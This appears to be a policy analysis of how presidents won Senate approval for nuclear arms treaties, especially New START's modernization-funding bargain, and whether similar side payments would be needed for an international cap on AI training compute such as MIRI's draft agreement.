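George W. Bush negotiated the Moscow Treaty in five months and faced no serious opposition in the Senate. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", mainly because it had no verification system of its own. The administration replied that START I's inspections were enough and that relations with Russia were improving. It also pointed out that it had already committed $1 billion to help secure Russia's dismantled weapons, the closest it came to offering funding in return for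 the Senate's approval.

The Senate rejected Kerry's proposals for stronger verification by 50 votes to 45, then approved the treaty unanimously in March 2003. Bush's critics had little bargaining power because they wanted a stronger treaty, and defeating this one would have left them with none. Obama's critics in 2010 could hold out for more because they were often content to have no treaty.

### What the paired cases can show

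Kreps and colleagues compare SALT I with SALT II and the Moscow Treaty with New START. The treaties in each pair come from the same era and limit the same kind of weapons, but a Republican president signed one and a Democrat signed the other. If a dovish reputation makes approval harder to win, the Democrat should have to concede more, and in both pairs he did. Nixon and Bush funded little they did not already want, while Carter raised his budget request against his own judgment and Obama said his nuclear spending plan was larger than he would have preferred.

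Letters and memos from these cases are good evidence that such bargaining happens, because they show senators stating what they wanted in return for their support and presidents trying to provide it. Vote counts are much weaker evidence. Of the 15 major agreements since 1945 that Kreps and colleagues list, Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved all of them. Democratic presidents signed six, and the Senate approved four. If the two failures had been distributed at random among the 15 agreements, there would have been a one in seven chance that both were Democratic treaties.

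The pairs also differ in ways other than the president's party. The Republican treaty came first each time, when relations with Moscow were better, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the president's reputation from that of worsening relations. Unlike the other half of SALT I, the Interim Agreement needed only simple majorities, because Nixon sent it to both chambers as an executive agreement.

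Republican presidents have also had trouble with arms control treaties. Kreps and colleagues note that Ford left Carter a nearly finished SALT II agreement, which suggests that the treaty was not bound to fail. But Miller points out that Ford had put it on hold in 1976 while Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination. Nixon signed a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but the Senate did not approve it until 1990, after negotiators had strengthened its verification rules. The Senate still attached safeguards, although the president at the time was a Republican.

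Their left-right scale places Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator, although his colleagues saw him as a conservative on defense.

### Polarization, Moscow and verification

Growing polarization could explain much of Obama's difficulty. In the 1960s, at least 76 percent of voting Republicans supported each of the three major treaties that Democratic presidents signed. Only a third of voting Republicans supported New START. At least 96 percent of voting Democrats supported every treaty that a Republican president signed.

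But polarization does not explain SALT II well, because Carter's hardest bargaining was with a senator from his own party. It also does not easily explain why many Republicans supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but almost none supported the test ban in 1999, although Clinton's impeachment had embittered the parties between the two votes.

The Senate has sometimes approved arms control treaties despite bad relations with Moscow. It approved the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and New START two years after Russia invaded Georgia. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did more harm to SALT II because it happened while senators were deciding whether to trust the Soviet Union.

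Public support for SALT II had been falling for months before that. Platt cites NBC News and Associated Press polls in which support dropped from 72 percent in April 1979 to 50 percent in July and 43 percent in September. He blames Carter's political management, especially the decision to present the treaty as a modest step toward a better one. This gave liberals little reason to fight for it and drew attention to its faults.

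The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues quote, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. That was before news of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the hearings and before Carter had given Nunn anything. If Caldwell is right, Carter's biggest mistake may have been losing time, though it is doubtful that he had enough votes in August without Nunn.

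No senator voted against the Moscow Treaty, which had the weakest verification provisions, while 26 voted against New START, which set up a new system of inspections. Kreps and colleagues suggest that the new system gave senators more to question. But senators who were mainly worried about cheating should have preferred New START, so their trust in Bush, or in the Russia of 2002, probably mattered more than verification.

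### When payments failed

Carter's offer failed after events changed senators' view of the Soviet Union. A larger defense budget could offset some of the risk senators saw in SALT II, but it could not make them trust the Soviets to keep their word. By January 1980, nothing Carter could have offered was likely to win the Senate's approval.

Clinton never found a credible Republican endorser, and he had less to offer than Kennedy. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so Kennedy could promise the Chiefs more of the tests they wanted. The 1996 treaty banned underground tests too. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2009 that opponents could dismiss any set of safeguards by arguing that nothing can replace testing. A senator who believed testing was irreplaceable had no reason to accept money for laboratories as compensation. New START was closer to the 1963 treaty in this respect,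 because it left Obama free to offer the modernization that Kyl wanted.

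## Were the promises kept, and did the spending outlast the treaty?

Obama had promised to request the money in the November 2010 plan, and in February 2011 he did, asking Congress for $7.6 billion for the NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2012. The request came with commitments on delivery systems and missile defense, and the Arms Control Association's *Funding for U.S. Nuclear Triad Set to Grow* put the whole package at almost $300 billion over a decade. But Congress gave the NNSA less than Obama requested, and his request a year later was smaller than planned.

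Here are the first four years of the plan, in billions of dollars for the NNSA's weapons work:

| Fiscal year | Planned in November 2010 | Requested by Obama | Provided by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 2014 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

Over the four years, the NNSA received about $2 billion (6 to 7 percent) less than planned. Obama's lower requests account for about $0.8 billion of this, and Congress's cuts account for the rest. About half of Congress's cuts came in 2013, through automatic reductions under a law that Obama had signed.

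The gap closed later. Congress gave the NNSA more than the planned amount in 2017, and by 2020 it was providing about $12.5 billion a year, compared with less than $10 billion in the plan. Over the full ten years the agency received about $89 billion. By that measure the government exceeded its promise, although most of the extra money came under Donald Trump, and some of it paid for work that was not in the 2010 plan.

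### The budget deal of 2011

In August 2011 Congress and Obama ended a fight over the federal debt limit by enacting the Budget Control Act, which capped the spending that Congress votes on annually for ten years. The act also created a committee of 12 members of Congress to find more savings, and required automatic cuts if it failed. The committee, which included Kyl, failed that November, and the automatic cuts began in March 2013.

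The four appropriators had tried to guard against something like this in December 2010 by asking Obama to treat the NNSA's weapons budget as defense spending. But the act also limited defense spending, so this offered little protection.

House appropriators had started cutting before the deal existed, so the deal does not fully explain the cut. In June 2011 the House Appropriations Committee, which Republicans had controlled since January, proposed cutting about $500 million from Obama's 2012 request. The final cut was $416 million, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. House members had not voted on the treaty and had promised nothing. But the Senate also had to agree to the final bill. Dianne Feinstein and Lamar Alexander, who led the responsible Senate subcommittee, had both signed the letter calling full funding "a long-term commitment by each of us".

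Obama himself retreated from the plan in February 2012, when he requested $7.58 billion for 2013. The NNSA's head, D'Agostino (2012), presented this as a 5 percent increase over the previous year, but it was $372 million below the plan (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on strategic forces, thought "falling 4 percent short" was reasonable because Obama had made the pledge nine months before the Budget Control Act became law (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

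The military was prepared to accept the delays. General Robert Kehler, who had succeeded Chilton as commander of US nuclear forces, said they brought "some increased risk but acceptable risk", according to *STRATCOM Chief Backs Modernization*. He was less comfortable about the years after 2013, because the administration had not yet settled its longer-term budget for the NNSA.

### The two buildings

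The 2013 request set back the CMRR, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, more than any other project. The administration postponed it by at least five years, which would save an estimated $1.8 billion over that period. A year earlier, Obama had certified to the Senate that he intended to speed up its design "to the extent possible". Kyl had told the Senate in January 2011 that he expected both buildings by 2020, and called this a "marching order" for the administration (Congressional Record).

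The Heritage Foundation's *Bait and Switch on Nuclear Modernization Must Stop* complained that the promises had "not survived the first year" of the treaty. This was fair in substance, though in law Obama had kept within the loose wording of his certification. Reif defended the decision on the merits, calling the CMRR one of the worst examples of runaway costs in the NNSA's budget.

The NNSA canceled the building in 2014 and moved its work into other laboratory space at Los Alamos. The need for plutonium work remained. The agency is now trying to reach a capacity of 80 plutonium pits a year "as close to 2030 as possible", as Congress requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

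The uranium building at Oak Ridge, the UPF, survived in a different form. In 2010 Kyl had worried about a delay of one or two years. In 2012 the building's designers found that the equipment would not fit inside, and that making the building taller and adjusting the rest of the design would cost about $540 million. Two years later a review team recommended several smaller buildings instead of one large one. The NNSA said it could finish them by 2025 for no more than $6.5 billion, the top of the range it had given in 2010. It has since raised its estimate to more than $10 billion and was still building in the summer of 2026.

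### Who broke the bargain?

Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, led the protests. His 2012 statement, *House Armed Services Strategic Forces Subcommittee Chairman Turner Statement on Defense Department*, described the treaty as "part of a very clear bargain". A later press release from his office, *Turner to Introduce the Maintaining the President's Commitment to Our Nuclear Deterrent*, called ratification "a package deal" and accused Obama of changing its terms.

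Administration officials could answer that they had asked for the full amount in 2012 and Congress had refused to provide it. But Turner told a conference that it "simply isn't good enough to try" when national security was at stake, ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported. Reif noted that the administration had never presented its projections as "fixed in stone", and had called them a "snapshot in time" that it would review each year.

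Both sides broke part of the bargain. Congress, including the Republican House, fell short first by providing less money than planned. Obama then stopped requesting the planned amounts, the one part he fully controlled. The new spending ceilings gave him a good excuse, but many Republicans, including Kyl and Corker, had voted for those ceilings.

Senators who felt cheated had little recourse, since the Senate can't take back its consent once a treaty is in force. The resolution of ratification gave them only the report on funding shortfalls. Congress triggered that report with its funding cut for 2012, having repeated the reporting requirement in that year's defense authorization act, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

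House Republicans sought a stronger remedy in 2012, when the House Armed Services Committee voted 34 to 28 to adopt an amendment by Turner. It would have delayed the treaty's reductions, and perhaps blocked them, if funding fell below the ten-year plan. By then the plan covered 2012 to 2021 and called for $88 billion for the NNSA and $125 billion for delivery systems, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The House passed the bill containing the amendment, but the final law, which the Democratic Senate also had to approve, let the reductions go ahead.

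Opponents of the treaty could have triggered Turner's proposal by voting against the money, a weakness it shared with the withdrawal clause that Kyl had dropped in 2010. The proposal would also have put the United States in breach of New START if the delay had lasted beyond February 2018, when the limits took effect.

The cuts in deployed weapons probably did not depend on the missing money. Reif argued that the reductions could go ahead with less than the $7.59 billion in dispute, because the NNSA's budget had still grown a great deal and contained waste. Turner's argument was stronger for warheads in storage. Without a plant to make new pits, the laboratories might want more spare warheads in case one type failed, but New START did not limit spares.

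Kyl, who had done the most to extract the promises, retired in January 2013 and could no longer enforce them from the Senate.

### The last phase in Europe

Obama also gave up part of his missile defense plan for Europe. In March 2013 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel canceled its fourth phase, which would have put interceptors in Poland to stop long-range missiles aimed at the United States. He blamed technical problems and Congress's cuts to the program's budget. At the same time he announced 14 more long-range interceptors for Alaska, which would raise the American total from 30 to 44.

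Republicans suspected that Obama had canceled the fourth phase of the missile defense plan as a favor to Moscow. A year earlier, a microphone had picked up Obama telling Medvedev that he would have "more flexibility" on missile defense after his reelection. If the cancellation was a concession, Obama got little for it, since Russia did not agree to further nuclear cuts. His letter to McConnell had left him room to change the plan, so critics could accuse him of bad faith but not of breaking a legal duty. The first three phases went ahead, although the base in Poland opened about five years late.

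### Missiles, submarines and bombers

The promises on delivery systems lasted better. At a hearing in March 2012, the subcommittee chairman said the main elements of the plan "appear to be intact", at a cost of more than $120 billion over ten years (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). The Pentagon had postponed the new submarine by two years but was going ahead with the bomber and had begun studying a new land-based missile.

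The United States is now replacing its land-based missiles, its missile submarines and its air-launched cruise missile. It is also building a new bomber, the B-21, but will keep the older B-52 in service, and the Navy is overhauling the submarines' Trident missiles for a second time. The new cruise missile that Kyl asked about in Arizona is in flight tests on the B-52 bomber. Liang (2026), in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, gives the costs of the main programs, shown here in billions of dollars:

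| Program | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia-class submarine | 9.6 | 16.1 |
| B-21 bomber | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Sentinel land-based missile | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Air-launched cruise missile | 0.8 | 1.5 |

A separate law also provided $4.5 billion to expand production of the bomber. The Navy expects to pay $146.4 billion to build 12 Columbia submarines, $20 billion more than it estimated two years earlier. It hopes to receive the first by the end of 2028.

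Sentinel, which will replace the Minuteman III, has had the most trouble. Pentagon officials have put its cost at roughly $141 billion, about $63 billion or 81 percent above the original estimate, Breaking Defense reported. The main problem is the silos, not the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but found that many were too old or too expensive to upgrade, so it now intends to dig 450 new ones. It may have to buy land for up to 120 of them, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026).

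The overrun led the Pentagon to revoke Sentinel's approval for full development in 2024, though work continued. Officials expected to restore the approval by the end of 2026 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). New cost figures were still not ready in September (Aviation Week, 2026, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). On December 5, an official said the approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

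In 2010, Mike Enzi of Wyoming wanted a guarantee of 450 silos and did not get one. The Air Force now plans to build 450 anyway, though it has only 400 missiles in service.

### The long-run bill

The latest ten-year estimate of nuclear costs is Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025). It divides the total of $946 billion as follows:

- $357 billion to operate and support nuclear forces
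- $309 billion to modernize delivery systems and the weapons they carry
- $129 billion for likely cost overruns
- $79 billion for command, communications and early-warning systems
- $72 billion to modernize the facilities and equipment of the weapons complex

Even this total is probably too low, because it includes only part of Sentinel's overrun, as ExchangeMonitor's *CBO report looks at escalating costs of U.S. nuclear forces* (2025) noted.

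The estimates have risen quickly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* put the ten-year cost at $494 billion, $94 billion more than the estimate two years earlier. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* put it at $756 billion. Part of the increase comes from the moving ten-year window, since each new estimate drops two years of design work and adds two years of production, which costs more. These totals are not directly comparable to the roughly $185 billion Obama promised in 2010, which left out much of the cost of operating the forces.

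The NNSA's budget allows a fairer comparison. For fiscal 2027 the agency requested $27.4 billion for weapons work, 35 percent more than Congress's regular appropriation for 2026. The 2010 plan included less than $10 billion for 2020, its final year. Even adjusted for inflation, the 2027 request is about twice the amount Kyl was bargaining over.

House appropriators are again resisting. According to the Congressional Research Service, their committee's bill would give the NNSA as a whole $5.7 billion less than it requested, while the armed services committees in both chambers want to authorize roughly the full amount. Authorizing committees can more easily recommend generous budgets because they don't have to find the money.

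Most of this spending had causes other than New START. The old submarines and missiles were wearing out regardless of what the Senate did in 2010. Trump's first administration added a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which Joe Biden opposed, and China's buildup has since given both parties another reason to spend. But in the 2010 bargain, a Democratic president committed in writing to modernizing or replacing all three kinds of delivery systems, which probably made the programs harder for later Democrats to oppose.

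### Turning the linkage around

Condition 9 of the resolution required the president to reconsider the treaty if modernization funding fell short, but it did not require any review of that funding if the treaty ended.

Some senators later argued that modernization and arms control should remain linked. Trump had criticized New START, and by 2018 its supporters feared that he would let it expire in 2021. At a Foreign Relations Committee hearing that September, Robert Menendez of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, warned that bipartisan support for modernization depended on continued arms control with Russia. Corker, by then the committee's chairman, also said that the two belonged together. He had also linked them in 2010, arguing that the treaty had produced the funding.

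Menendez never had to carry out the warning. Trump left office without extending New START, and in February 2021 Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years. The treaty allowed one such extension, which did not need another Senate vote.

The threat would have been hard to carry out anyway. In 2010, 34 senators could block the treaty, so a minority had great bargaining power. Stopping a weapons program usually takes a majority, and it gets harder once companies have contracts and workers in many states. Democrats who believed the old submarines needed replacing would also have been threatening to give up something they wanted.

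Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress when New START expired in 2026, and funding for nuclear modernization continued. They lost control of Congress in the November elections, so Democrats will have more say over the budget from January 2027. Because the treaty has already expired, Democrats could offer the funding only in return for a new one.

### The end of the treaty

New START had stopped working properly well before it expired. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Senators had spent much of 2010 worrying that Russia would leave the treaty over missile defense. Instead, in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Kyiv, but said it would still respect the treaty's limits.

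The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and left the two countries "without any legally binding restrictions on their nuclear forces" (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). Putin had offered to keep to the main limits voluntarily for another year. Trump said he wanted a "better agreement" that would include China (Averre 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*).

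American and Russian envoys may have informally agreed to stay within the treaty's limits for six months while they began talks, according to a news report discussed in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Lewis pointed out that without verification or agreed definitions, Russia "can basically do whatever it wants", and he suspected the same was true of the United States. He thought American submarines might soon go to sea with more warheads, and that the Navy could probably reopen the missile tubes it had disabled under the treaty.

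If the truce existed, it did not lead to serious talks. In August, when the six months would have run out, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had turned down Moscow's offer and that the two governments were not in dialogue. A Russian source saw no point in making new proposals (Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)).

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Trump spoke of reducing "the number of nuclear weapons on Earth" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026).

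The three leaders also repeated the old statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Woolf had recommended in July that governments start by reissuing such statements, so the summit had some value, but it did not limit anyone's weapons.

China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. In one slight sign of movement, Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. However, Trump told Fox News that day that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be "a hard thing" for him to do.

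### Was the price too high?

Some disarmament groups opposed the spending from the beginning. In May 2010, when Obama submitted the treaty and his first spending plan, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Obama Bails Out Arms Reduction Treaty by Dramatically Increasing Nuclear Weapons Budgets* objected that the NNSA's weapons budget would grow by more than 40 percent, from $6.4 billion to $9 billion in 2018. It calculated that this was 43 percent above the average for similar work during the Cold War. The group thought giving the laboratories a "blank check" contradicted Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

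It also argued that the laboratories were using the treaty to get more funding. It cited Los Alamos slides about the nuclear test ban, which said there was little technical difference between ratifying the ban and continuing the existing moratorium on tests. The slides listed "Get more money" among the ways to preserve the laboratory's abilities. They show that people at Los Alamos understood the opportunity, but not that the buildings were sound or that the money was unnecessary.

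Supporters of the bargain could reply that New START was never meant to stop modernization. Article V expressly permitted it, so Obama gave up nothing the treaty would have secured. In return, the United States got limits on Russia's deployed long-range weapons for 15 years and the right to inspect Russian bases. The two countries carried out a total of 328 inspections before the pandemic, none of which would have happened without the Republican votes for the treaty.

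The treaty added at most about $15 billion to the NNSA's planned budget over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, and some of that paid for repairs the government would have had to make eventually. If the alternative was no treaty and a slightly smaller weapons budget, the bargain looks reasonable even to someone who would rather not have spent the money. The critics have a stronger case if Obama could have won the Senate's approval for less. He may have been able to, because Corker and Isakson had supported the treaty in committee before the November increase.

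The strongest case against the bargain is that the weapons it funded will long outlast the treaty. The inspections ended after nine years and the limits after fifteen, but the Columbia submarines should remain in service into the 2080s. In the spring of 2026, Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, a longtime critic of the laboratory, complained that the United States had let New START expire, despite Russia's interest in extending the limits, while investing in "ever more diverse kinds of nuclear weapons".

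Obama's negotiators could not have entirely prevented the spending from outlasting the treaty. Russia would not have signed a permanent treaty, and nobody would build a submarine to last only as long as an arms agreement. But they might have asked for a requirement that Congress review the spending plan if the treaty lapsed. Kyl had asked for the opposite, a right to reconsider the treaty if the spending lapsed. The administration needed Republican votes in 2010, so it was in a poor position to make demands.

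## Would deeper cuts in AI computing power need similar payments?

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the computing power used for AI. None of them is before the Senate, so any estimate of what senators would want in return for their votes has to be inferred from arms control. A deep cut would probably require larger payments than New START did, because it would reduce the income of large companies and because some of the obvious payments would undo the cap. A mild limit might need no payment.

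### What a cap would limit

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a model agreement that the United States and China would lead. Its main limits apply to training, the process in which a developer adjusts an AI model on large amounts of data until it performs well. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a computer carries out. It contains:

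- a ban on training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP
- a ban on further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP
- monitoring and advance approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP
- a rule that any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared site open to inspectors

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect companies and universities but very few individuals. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A company that hid a few small groups of chips would therefore struggle to train a banned model on them.

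A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to open its code and data to an international technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the site. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training even a medium-sized model. New START's inspectors, by comparison, could only check weapons against a list.

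The ban on large training runs applies at levels of computing below what developers were already using. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used about three times the permitted amount to train its V3 model, and in mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models were over the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the researchers chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the same thresholds.

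A second proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would block training above a critical threshold. Governments could restrict the supply of chips through licenses and export controls, or require hardware that prevents large data centers from exceeding the threshold without authorization. A government could install these controls before deciding whether to use them, which would postpone the hardest votes.

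### Freezes, cuts and a moving limit

MIRI's draft combines a freeze on computing power with a reduction. It would make new training runs smaller, but companies could keep their chips in monitored sites and continue running their existing models.

A fixed limit on training would become looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after three years would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as much at the start.

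To keep AI abilities constant, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which monitoring now begins. The 16-chip limit would also fall, to less than one H100 after three years and to roughly the power of a home computer after four. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to police home computers, so their draft also bans research that would make training more efficient.

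The draft lets officials tighten the limits without a new treaty or any involvement by the Senate. The director of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

Senators would probably object to a commission changing limits on computing power without their approval. In 2010 they insisted that any new limit on missile defense, even one agreed in the joint commission with Russia, be submitted to them as a treaty amendment. Giving them the same assurance on computing power would cost a president no money, but a limit that needed 67 Senate votes for every change could not keep up with AI methods that improve threefold a year.

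### The votes each route would need

A president who signed a treaty like MIRI's would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, as Obama did for New START, so 34 senators could block it. Congress would probably have to pass an ordinary law as well, because the cap would restrict private companies, while New START limited weapons that the government owned. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American businesses, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, the agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

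Congress could also approve the whole agreement by ordinary law, as it did with the Interim Agreement on missile launchers in 1972. That takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and in practice 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Opponents would need 41 senators to block the agreement, instead of the 34 needed to block a treaty, but they could also block it in the House.

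Setting the cap by law has an advantage for anyone who is being paid, because the same law can contain the money and the two could take effect together. Republican senators in 2010 had to settle for promises about future budgets, which were weakly enforced.

Executive action needs no vote in Congress, and the government had already used it to restrict individual AI models by July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use a model but did not limit how much computing went into it. A president might stretch such powers to cover training, but the next president could reverse the policy, and only Congress could provide money to compensate companies.

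Neither party has close to 67 Senate seats. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress while Donald Trump remains president, so an ordinary law would also need support from both parties unless Congress could override a veto.

Even milder rules have had trouble in Congress. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement among lawmakers in September 2026, although members of the Senate Commerce Committee from both parties were negotiating. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence".

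### What the AI companies have asked for

Some of the people a cap would hurt have asked for limits. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signers included chief executives and chief scientists. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated development, AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems.

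The signers wanted the means to slow down later, as the blogger thezvi pointed out while endorsing the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask for a cap or an immediate slowdown. Competition is part of their reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing alone.

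Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing and auditing of models
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves
- government measures to pace the most advanced development

The speed limit might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

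On December 2, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

These requests are far less restrictive than MIRI's draft. A company that waits 90 days between models can keep using its chips and serving its customers, then train a larger model. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could not train the larger model. Support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of support for a cut, and support would probably shrink as the cut got deeper.

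### Who would object

David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, has opposed even the companies' milder requests. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down by themselves but should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process for new models that would replace product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker.

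CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that Sacks told an interviewer the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the leading companies might want rules that keep new competitors out.

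That suspicion is reasonable for rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. It is less reasonable for a deep cut in computing power, because limiting the size of models would take away leading companies' main advantage over smaller rivals.

Trump has preferred voluntary promises. In September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) noted that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

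TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reported that, at the same meeting, Trump backed building more data centers. The guests included Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Chip makers could accept a rule about audits, but they would probably fight a real reduction in computing power because they would lose sales if their customers could no longer train larger models.

Towns and states with data centers would probably disagree about deeper cuts. MIRI's draft would let the technical body require countries to move their chips into fewer sites to make monitoring easier. The chosen places would keep their data centers and might gain some, much as Oak Ridge gained from the uranium building in 2010. The others would lose jobs and tax revenue, and their senators would want something in return.

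Concern about China might be the hardest objection to answer with money. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want China in the agreement from the start. A senator who doubted that China would keep the agreement could cite the same estimate as a reason to vote no.

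### Where the comparison with New START breaks down

Kreps and colleagues' theory of the ratification premium explains part of this. Few senators can judge whether China could hide a large training run, so they would look for a colleague who can. A president known for wanting to slow AI down would have trouble persuading them, as Obama did with New START, and would have to offer more for that colleague's endorsement if the cuts were deeper.

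But in that theory, a cut frees money for other uses, so even a hawk gets something from a treaty. A country that cuts its computing power gives up products and income. It might save some electricity and construction spending, but a senator would probably still see the cut as a loss and ask for more to make up for it.

The starting positions also differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 60 units of computing power and China has 20, giving the United States 75 percent of the total. Much would then depend on the form of the agreement.

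| Agreement | US share if China complies | US share if China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 60 and 20 | 75% | 60% (China grows to 40) |
| Both cut by half, to 30 and 10 | 75% | 60% (China stays at 20) |
| Same ceiling of 10 for both | 50% | 33% (China stays at 20) |

The common ceiling is by far the worst option for the country that is ahead. New START set common ceilings, but the United States and Russia had arsenals of similar size, so neither gave up a lead. MIRI's ceiling applies to each training run and not to a country's total, but it would have a similar effect, because American companies could no longer use their larger supply of chips to train larger models. Proportional cuts might need smaller payments to get through the Senate, but China would have reason to refuse them because they would preserve the American lead.

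The number of interested parties may matter more than any of this. Kreps and colleagues caution that few interest groups get involved in arms control, and they leave companies and voters out of their model. They also note that scholars have studied side payments more often in trade policy than in security. A compute cap looks more like a trade agreement in this respect, because particular companies, workers and towns would know in advance that they would lose. Congress addressed that problem in trade in 1962 by creating aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports.

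An expert's endorsement can't solve the problem either. Corker or Alexander could reassure colleagues that a treaty with Russia was safe, but a senator from a state with many data centers might vote against a cap on computing power to protect that industry, even if quite certain that China would comply.

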